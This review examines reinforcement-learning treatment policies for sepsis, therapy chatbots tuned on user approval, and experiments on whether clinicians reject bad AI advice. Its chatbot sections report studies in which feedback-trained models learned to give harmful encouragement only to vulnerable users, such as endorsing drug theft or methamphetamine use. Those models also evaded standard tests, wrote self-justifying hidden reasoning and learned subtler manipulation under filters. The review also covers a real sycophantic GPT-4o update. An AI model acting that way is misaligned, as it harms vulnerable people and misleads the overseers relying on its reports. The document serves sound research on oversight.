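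No explanation of the policy could have exposed this. A faithful explanation would be that patients in state 412 who received the low dose died less often, which is true. It couldn't include the influence of mottled skin because the policy had no data about skin. A list of the policy's inputs might still help Grace's doctor, who could notice that skin isn't among them and check Grace's skin herself. But she wouldn't learn from the list that the recommendation was wrong, or by how much.

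The AI Clinician's developers knew about one such problem. When doctors stop treatment because a patient is dying, they are no longer trying to maximise survival, but an algorithm trained on those decisions would wrongly treat them as attempts to improve survival. The developers removed patients who had been on vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. This was sensible, but it wouldn't exclude a patient who had asked never to be put on vasopressors.

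Conversely, the system had some information before the doctors did. The records list laboratory results at the time of the blood sample, but doctors had to wait for them. Shifting the results of slow tests four hours later made no significant difference to the policy's estimated value. That was reassuring, but the researchers could run this check only because the doctors lacked the results temporarily.

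*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) lists three questions for readers of such studies: whether the system had access to all the variables that influence treatment, how many patients the evaluation effectively uses, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future. Statistics alone can't answer the first question, as the same group had noted in 2018, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they look at. The guidelines also conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. A policy close to what doctors already do has more data to support it, but it can improve less on their current practice.

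### Testing for known hazards

A few years later, some of the developers examined the AI Clinician's safety using four clinical hazards, an approach that doesn't require estimating survival (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). According to Imperial College London's *Translational AI in critical care*, experts defined the scenarios, and the team compared the system's performance with that of human clinicians. The team also showed that adjusting the reward could improve the system within preset safety limits.

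Suppose, as an invented example, that one hazard is leaving a patient without a vasopressor when blood pressure is below 55. The auditors find every step in the records where the pressure was that low and compare how often the policy recommends no vasopressor with how often doctors gave none. This comparison needs no weights and includes all the relevant patients. Hospital staff could understand the result without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. The method is a more systematic version of what Jeter and colleagues did with one patient.

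Some of the hazards counted against doctors in the comparison may not have been mistakes, because a doctor who gave no vasopressor may have had an unrecorded reason, such as the patient's wishes. A policy can also pass all four tests and still be dangerous in a way the experts hadn't considered.

Adjusting the reward has limits too. An entirely false estimate can outweigh one of the penalties that Zhao criticised. In the example of state 412, the low dose appears to raise survival by 15 percentage points, worth 30 points of reward before discounting, but actually lowers survival. A 10-point penalty would not stop the policy from recommending that dose. It also makes sense to test an adjusted policy on new hazards, since its designers trained it with the old ones in mind.

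### Sepsis policies in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials, and in 2019 they repeated that the system was not ready for clinical use. Researchers have since shown its suggestions to doctors in experiments such as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, but these experiments test how doctors respond to the advice and don't measure whether patients do better.

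Prospective evidence is easier to find for programs that detect sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes an early-warning system studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. This result may be partly confounded, because patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed from the rest. In independent testing, a widely used competing system caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

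Zhao finds that intensive-care studies still commonly train treatment policies on one or two databases and report the policies' estimated values or agreement with doctors. He recommends moving in stages from replaying old records to silent deployment, in which the program runs without showing anyone its advice, and then to limited use and controlled trials. He also points out that, even with better historical data, patients may reach conditions that were rare under the old treatment once doctors follow a new policy, and the policy will be least reliable there.

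Newer work has changed both the objective and how policies are evaluated. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives the policy's objective from clinical narratives. These notes may include some reasons for treatment decisions that numerical records omit, such as mottled skin, but a reward learned from text could be harder to audit than a fixed reward of +100 for survival.

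*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports its system's estimated policy value separately for simple and complex cases. It also has experts score the options on a grid of treatments, and it counts the highest-scoring dose as optimal. An auditor can check these scores by asking other experts, but cannot check a policy value of 84.5 that way. Because the scores measure agreement with expert opinion, they are least informative when experts disagree about the right dose.

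## Therapy chatbots trained on user approval

The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses, and a doctor could look up its choice for any of 750 states. A therapy chatbot has no such list, because it writes its own replies. Many chatbots run on large language models, which produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers often tune these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that usually depends on whether a person, or another model standing in for one, approved of the reply. Approval is an awkward proxy reward for therapy, since a good therapist sometimes has to say things patients don't want to hear.

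### From ratings to replies

Ruth, a hypothetical user with social anxiety, tells a chatbot that she wants to skip a colleague's leaving party. The chatbot could tell her that she deserves a quiet evening (reply A) or ask whether she could manage twenty minutes at the party (reply B). Many therapists would prefer B because avoiding feared situations tends to keep anxiety going, but Ruth may well prefer A that evening.

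Nobody can rate every possible reply. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 pieces. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies people will prefer. A common formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply. If raters choose reply A over reply B 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher. It can then score replies that nobody has rated.

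The chatbot next writes several replies to the same message, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One recent method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reply's score with the group's average. If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so the first becomes more likely and the last two less likely. In the standard version, every word of the first reply gets the same credit, even if only one sentence raised the score.

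An auditor could in principle recover three predictions and three bonuses for a weekly recommendation in the pain programme, but there is nothing equivalent for the chatbot's reply to Ruth. Her state is the whole conversation plus whatever the app has stored about her, and the chatbot normally doesn't calculate r when it answers. Training has already spread the raters' preferences across billions of numerical weights. An auditor with the transcript, the model version and the random seed might reproduce the reply and see how probable each word was, but could not tell from this why A was more probable than B.

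### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward bad advice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developers had already trained to behave safely. In the therapy-like part, each simulated user described one of 12 problems, such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and the model replied once. Another language model, playing the user, rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

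When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. It told one invented user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever, and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers next made only some of the users vulnerable. The model received notes implying that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and notes describing the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

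It may seem surprising that 2% is enough. The table shows why, with invented ratings.

| What the model does | Rating from independent users (98%) | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives candid advice to everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Agrees with everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Agrees only with vulnerable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The model earns the most reward by agreeing only with vulnerable users, because it loses no reward with other users. A developer watching the average would see it rise by 0.1 points and probably think the model had improved slightly. Reading transcripts might not help much either, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

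The model could single out vulnerable users without being told who they were. In one variation, half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red. In another, the notes and opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which users were vulnerable. It often misjudged them, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, compared with 20% of those with other users.

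Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The second used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the therapy model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In a separate test with a booking assistant, filtering stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

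Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. The extra safety examples improved the scores without fixing the therapy conversations, which is arguably worse than having no effect.

The users were simulated and the model was small even for 2024, although the researchers found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment therefore can't measure how often real chatbots do this, but it shows that a chatbot can get a good average rating while seriously harming a few people. Whether someone is harmed can depend on a detail as irrelevant as their favourite colour.

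### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached real users on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

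OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Ruth's two replies show how the weights can determine which reply wins. Suppose the main signal gives A 0.5 and B 0.8, while users' ratings give A 0.9 and B 0.4. If users' ratings make up 20% of the reward, B wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, A wins by 0.66 to 0.64, even though the scores from users and the main signal are the same.

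The effect of training on thumbs-up ratings is hard to isolate in this episode because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and could offer only a probable cause, even with full access to the model and its rewards.

The update did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before.

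### Counselling models graded by other models

Researchers who train counselling models have tried to find better rewards than approval. *When Clients Stop Following* describes one based on a simulated client's emotions. The model gains up to 1 point when the client's emotional score rises and loses up to 1 when it falls. It also earns a reward for moving on to the next stage of counselling, and a larger one if the client feels good at the time. A question that makes a client cry therefore lowers the model's reward immediately, and asking it benefits the model only if the client later feels better or the counselling moves forward.

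*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) combines several rewards, including one for fluent text and one for correctly identifying the patient's emotion, because a model can satisfy a single reward's rules with clinically meaningless replies. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) considered GRPO with other models as judges but dropped it after repeated training failures, partly because a smooth reward was hard to design. *PRMB* (2026) notes that little research has systematically checked whether reward models capture the long-term goals of therapy.

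The most thorough recent test concerns psychiatric intake, the first interview with a new patient, rather than therapy. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model on conversations with simulated patients. After each interview, a larger Google model graded the whole conversation and penalized safety failures. The evaluation used 28 items in five categories. Diagnosis and management carry about half the weight, so the interviewer can't get a high score through empathy alone.

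This reward is easier to audit than a thumbs-up. The researchers published the weights (3 each for management and diagnosis, 2 each for communication and assessment, 1 for documentation), and anyone can check that the category scores add up to the overall score of 0.706, up from 0.379 before training. The training reward also included more detailed checks. A language model wrote the reference answers for the 48,243 training cases, and clinicians did not review each one.

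To see whether the improvement was real, the researchers had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 pairs of interviews, each pair consisting of one interview with the trained model and one with the original. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which model was which, rated the trained model's transcript higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. This is good evidence that training against a model's judgement can produce improvements that experts recognise.

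The grader was much less reliable at telling which interview in a pair was better, though.

| | Psychiatrist favoured the trained model | Psychiatrist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Grader favoured the trained model | 41 pairs | 14 pairs |
| Grader did not | 5 pairs | 0 pairs |

The grader favoured the trained model in all 14 pairs where the psychiatrist did not. Overall agreement was 68.3%, slightly below the 72.2% expected by chance given how often both favoured the trained model. Some of the disagreement may come from the psychiatrists, since only one rated each transcript. But a model trained to score well with a grader is likely to become good at whatever that grader overrates. The gain from training shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 when a model from another company graded the simulated interviews.

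Safety also improved, but not enough for unsupervised use. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, the trained model failed to send patients in acute danger to urgent care 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%. Many of these patients had hidden a crisis behind an ordinary complaint. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription but can't detect that the model failed to ask a question. Explanations attached to replies have the same limit, because a clinician could read an accurate reason for every reply and still not notice that the model never asked about suicide.

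They also warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to open up might learn manipulative shortcuts. This risk would remain even if the reward did not depend on users' approval.

### What companies disclose

Most of this work is still research. *The application of AI-driven digital phenotyping and interventions in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the human evidence for reinforcement learning in the field as "mostly experimental", with reward and causality as its main limitations. But at least one company says publicly that it uses reinforcement learning in a therapy product.

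Slingshot AI's press release *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* describes three phases of training for its chatbot, Ash. The model first learned from behavioural health data, and clinicians then refined it. Finally, reinforcement learning adapts each user's experience "based on signals from the conversation", both immediate and longer-term. On the product-launch site Product Hunt, the makers wrote that they train "based on what works". Neither statement identifies the signals or defines what counts as working.

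According to Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a marketing page from the company that provides Ash's computing power, the reward has three sources. The first, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts, has the greatest weight. The second combines signals from users, including ratings, cues in their language and whether they return to the app. The third is the judgement of a general-purpose language model.

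That order of priority is sensible, but its effect is hard to judge without the actual weights. In Ruth's example, the less demanding reply won even though users' ratings made up only 40% of the reward. Returning to the app is also ambiguous. Ruth might come back because the chatbot is helping her, or because she has stopped seeing anyone else, and she might leave because she has recovered. The press release contrasts Ash with general-purpose assistants "designed to tell users what they want to hear", yet Ash's reward reportedly includes user ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI suspected of encouraging flattery.

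Nebius also reports that 76% of users in a ten-week trial had fewer symptoms of depression. As with REACT, the result covers the whole package, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

The same caution applies to Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. Those results are not evidence about reward-based training, and they don't carry over to a chatbot with a different objective.

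Other companies describe their training data rather than a reward. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* cites industry estimates of more than 100 therapy chatbots. Talkspace, an online therapy company, says it trained its chatbot Tee on messages between therapists and clients and on thousands of risky scenarios. One scenario was a question Stanford researchers had used to test chatbots, in which a person who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges. Training on this question makes sense for safety, but it makes Tee's answer weak evidence of how it would handle a different hint of suicide risk. The article doesn't mention reinforcement learning, though Talkspace may still use it.

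### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Ruth's chatbot might write, "She is exhausted and needs rest. I should support her decision." A clinician could follow this far more easily than a list of weights. But the model generates this text in the same way as its replies, so the reasoning can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

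Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning of a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable. The model had not used written reasoning during training. Afterwards, they told it to plan its reply in a hidden notepad and to keep questioning its own motives. One invented user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. In the notepad, the model wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. Its reply told him to take a small dose but did not mention keeping him coming back.

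In its notes, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning." Training had rewarded only the replies, but the reasoning changed to support them. When asked afterwards to justify harmful replies, the model reliably presented them as harmless. These findings are qualitative and come from an extreme prompt, and the researchers doubt that the notes show how the model reached its answers. They don't report how often the notes were faithful.

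The favourite-colour experiment suggests a way to measure how often a model's written reasoning discloses a factor that changed its advice. An auditor could run 200 conversations twice, changing only the colour in the user's notes. If the advice changed in 80 of them and the reasoning mentioned colour in 12 of those 80, the disclosure rate would be 15%. In the other 68, a clinician would have read an explanation that left out a factor that changed the advice. The result would apply only to that cue and that version of the model, so the auditor would need to repeat the test for other versions and other cues, such as signs of loneliness or past ratings.

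It is easier to check whether a written account matches the conversation. In the intake study, the psychiatrists also looked for invented details, including symptoms in the model's summary that nobody had discussed. They found such errors in 5 of 60 interviews with the original model and 1 of 60 with the trained one, a difference that could be due to chance. A summary that passes this check may still give the wrong reason for the model's advice.

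Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal problems that the reply conceals. Anyone who read the notes on Pedro would have stopped that conversation. Notes that mention keeping a user dependent are a good reason to investigate, but notes that mention only the user's well-being are little reassurance, since the harmful model wrote those too. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good would also be risky, because a model that loses points for suspicious notes might learn to write harmless-looking ones. Similarly, when a filter removed the booking assistant's lies, the model learned a subtler way to get the same approval.

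A reviewer should therefore combine the notes with checks that don't rely on the model's own account. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest a checklist outside the model that keeps an interview open until it has covered the mandatory safety questions. In Ruth's case, suppose the app has stored her low ratings of earlier replies that challenged her. The reviewer can delete those stored ratings and rerun the conversation several times, because the wording varies by chance. If the chatbot now usually suggests twenty minutes at the party, her need for rest was at best part of the reason for its original advice.

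## What clinicians do when shown a recommendation with an explanation

Nobody checks what Ruth's chatbot tells her before she sees it, but developers usually intend a treatment policy to advise a clinician, who can reject the advice. This protects patients only if clinicians notice when the advice is wrong, and one argument for explanations is that they help clinicians notice. Several research teams have tested how clinicians respond.

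Study results are easy to misread because "the explanation helped" can mean four things. Suppose Dana's therapist sees the recommendation "short message" with the explanation "main factor: improved sleep". The therapist may like the explanation, trust the program more because of it, or follow the recommendation. Or, if Dana needs a full session, the explanation may help the therapist see that the recommendation is wrong and reject it.

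The rate at which clinicians reject bad recommendations is the only measure of whether an explanation supports oversight. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and therapists accept 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. The designers add explanations, and acceptance rises to 90% for both. Therapists now follow 18 more good recommendations and two more bad ones. Patients may be better off on average, and therapists would probably report more trust in a survey. But they now reject only one of the ten wrong recommendations instead of three, so they are a weaker check on the program. A plausible explanation can worsen *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

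### Negotiating with a sepsis policy

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients taken from real records. The AI was a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had rebuilt from newer data. Each clinician decided one case without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the AI's description of the patient, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

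On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful when its written recommendation came with a chart of measurements than when it came alone. They also said the version with the chart increased their confidence more. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no advice (about 30 of 72 decisions versus 8 of 24). That difference could easily be due to chance.

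Even the 42% figure overstates how often clinicians followed the AI, because in two of the four cases most senior doctors chose the same treatment without seeing its advice. Clinicians sided with the AI against the majority of senior doctors in only 6 of the 72 decisions.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three either accepted a recommendation completely or dismissed it. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, or agree with both and postpone one. This may well be good medicine, but it makes the policy harder to evaluate. The policy's estimate for a treatment assumes that doctors give the whole combination now and follow the policy afterwards, so it doesn't cover a doctor who gives half of it and waits two hours.

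The chart of measurements also explained only why the software had put a patient in one of its 750 groups, not why patients in that group should get a particular dose. One doctor was surprised to find blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, where he had expected a pressure reading. Another rejected a recommendation because she couldn't see why low blood urea nitrogen was a reason to start fluids, which the chart could not have explained.

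The higher ratings are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because everyone saw the versions in the same order and had more practice with the AI by the time the charts appeared. No one knew which recommendations were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the seven who ignored the AI were right to do so.

### Prescribing with and without an explanation

The AI Clinician's developers co-wrote *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which reports an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour in 12 cases. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements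 on which the patient was most typical of her group, so it too explained the grouping and not the dose.

The researchers compared doctors' prescriptions for the same patient with and without the added information.

| Added information | Average difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
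| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 without it, not a significant difference. They may have read it very quickly or skipped it. Trainees rated its usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97, and doctors who rated it highly did not follow the advice more closely. The researchers therefore doubt that doctors' own ratings are a good way to judge explanations.

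An explanation that doesn't make recommendations more influential on average could still be useful. If it persuaded doctors to follow good advice and reject bad advice, the two effects might cancel out. To test this, the researchers would have needed some recommendations they knew were bad.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how 38 intensive-care doctors responded to bad advice. They worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) had already reported where 19 of these doctors looked. Because both papers describe the same experiment, neither independently confirms the other.

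Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses before and after seeing the advice, which the researchers had invented. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerous, such as sharply raising the vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Four explanations appeared around each recommendation:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, in the policy's own estimate
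- the predicted change in the risk of death
- the five most important measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced the policy

The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, which includes cases where the doctor let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice. At that rate, about five of the roughly 13 unsafe recommendations they didn't stop would probably have gone to a colleague anyway.

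A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute, the AI makes an unsafe recommendation of 0.50, and she settles on 0.18. She moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between her plan and the recommendation, so her influence score is 0.2. She would count as having stopped the unsafe recommendation, even though she nearly doubled her dose. In the experiment, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but the influence score did not differ significantly between unsafe and safe advice. It is somewhat reassuring that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

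Colleagues can weaken oversight too. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had first wanted to stop.

Eye tracking showed that while the doctors decided, their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The average for each explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but an increase of a quarter could be real. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice, though they also say that 19 doctors were too few to settle the matter. Doctors' ratings of the explanations were again unrelated to how much they looked at them.

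The study's design makes it impossible to tell whether the explanations helped. Every doctor saw explanations, so we don't know how many unsafe recommendations doctors would have stopped without them. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. A careful doctor might have noticed that an explanation didn't fit a dangerous dose, but the explanation could not have contained the clues that a real system's faulty reasoning might leave.

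### Wrong advice about antidepressants

The closest test of explanations as a safeguard is an online experiment that did not involve reinforcement learning. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician made 5 choices without advice and 12 with recommendations that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of machine-learning models. A third of the recommendations were wrong.

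Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and clinicians scored 1 for picking a drug rated as a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. One explanation, a placebo, was only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Another listed four features of the patient's history. A third gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep.

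| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice. Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299, and correct ones raised it to 0.384, but the increase was not significant. Overall, clinicians did no better with the advice than without it. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation, so they lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. That result depends on the share of recommendations that were correct, which the researchers chose.

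Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. But that score was significantly below only one other, the score with no advice. It was slightly below the score for wrong advice without an explanation (0.298), and the margins of error overlap widely. The experiment shows that wrong advice does harm and that none of these explanations clearly prevented it, but not that the explanations added to the harm.

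Clinicians didn't notice the effect on their own work. They were about as confident in their choices after wrong recommendations (3.62 out of 5) as after correct ones (3.65). Those who knew most about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Choosing at random among the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card, so some who appeared sceptical may have been answering hastily.

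### Psychologists on what would earn their trust

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists used fictional patients to try out a model that predicts which of four treatment programmes suits a patient: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The model learned from the clinic's past choices, not through reinforcement learning.

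The psychologists liked seeing how uncertain each prediction was, which features counted for and against it, and how it related to familiar questionnaire scores. They first made sense of the model, then considered the risks, then decided when to rely on it. They were willing to use it for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, if it flagged suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing evidence of how well it performed, although the interviewers had asked directly whether such evidence would help.

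A hospital that ignored these sensible conditions would probably end up with software that nobody used. But an explanation can gain clinicians' trust without helping them catch errors. Kelly and colleagues report that the explanations won trust partly because they resembled the psychologists' own reasoning. The model had learned to imitate choices made at the same clinic, so it might repeat errors the psychologists overlook, and explanations that resemble their reasoning would not reveal those errors.

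### What a fair test needs

The table shows which responses each team measured. The row for Festor and colleagues covers both papers on the simulated ward.

| Study | Liking | Trust | Following advice | Rejecting bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | Ratings of the AI's usefulness | Ratings of its effect on confidence, and interviews | Yes | No |
| *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* | Ratings of the explanation | Attitudes to AI and willingness to use it | Yes | No |
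| Festor and colleagues | Ratings of the explanations | Not directly | Yes | Yes, but always with explanations |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Ratings of the recommendation | Not directly | Yes | Yes, with and without explanations |
| Kelly and colleagues | Interviews | Interviews | No | No |

A fair test of whether clinicians reject bad advice needs planted errors, and the results depend on how hard those errors are to spot. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses because experts often disagree about moderate ones, and they acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often doctors stop bad advice. An intensive-care doctor doesn't need an explanation to reject an obviously excessive dose. By contrast, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about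 a skin problem.

Researchers could create subtler errors without relying on expert opinion by planting them in the data. For example, they could add an extra zero to the step count of Ray, the veteran with back pain, and let the real algorithm produce its recommendation and explanation. The input would definitely be wrong, and the therapist would have a fair chance to notice if the explanation mentioned the step count.

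Some clinicians must also see the same advice without an explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation from the clinician's own knowledge. A placebo explanation, like the one Jacobs and colleagues used, is also useful. If it persuades people as well as a real explanation does, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation and not its content.

The working conditions should be realistic too. Doctors in the simulated ward had no time pressure and no other patients to look after, and they spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. A third of the advice they saw was unsafe. In a real hospital, one recommendation in a hundred might be unsafe, and a doctor who has just seen 80 good ones may stop checking.

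Researchers also need to count the safe recommendations that doctors stop, since a doctor who stopped everything would catch every error. At the rates from the simulated ward, if 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 8 of those 10, but also about 287 of the 990 safe ones. A useful explanation would help doctors stop more unsafe recommendations without stopping more safe ones, or stop fewer safe ones without letting more unsafe ones through.

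Such a test would have to be large. If doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations without explanations and 93% with them, researchers would need about 160 unsafe recommendations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the simulated ward had 76 in all.

### Whether better explanations would help

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested poor ones. In both experiments that used the AI Clinician's own recommendations, the explanations covered how the software grouped patients but not why it chose the dose, so it isn't surprising that doctors got little from them.

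Some evidence, mostly from diagnosis, supports this reply. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports that when both people and the AI had started with the wrong answer, seeing the explanation for the AI's answer sometimes helped people reach the right one. Oversight requires this kind of correction, but the participants were members of the public reading radiology reports, not clinicians choosing treatments.

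*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared several displays with a standard clinical score. Participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases when the AI showed how much each feature contributed, against 30% with the clinical score. The extra tests might catch missed infections or might just add to the amount of testing. The differences between the types of AI explanation were not significant, so this result gives little reason to think a better type would have changed what participants did.

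Other evidence goes against the reply. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. In the antidepressant experiment, the average score with wrong advice was best when the explanation was a rule of thumb, as one might hope of the explanation with the most clinical content, but that advantage was not significant either.

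Even a better explanation may be hard to judge. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that some doctors complained that the measurements in the explanation made no physiological sense. It also points out that if an AI has found a pattern doctors don't know about, its explanation will probably look implausible to them.

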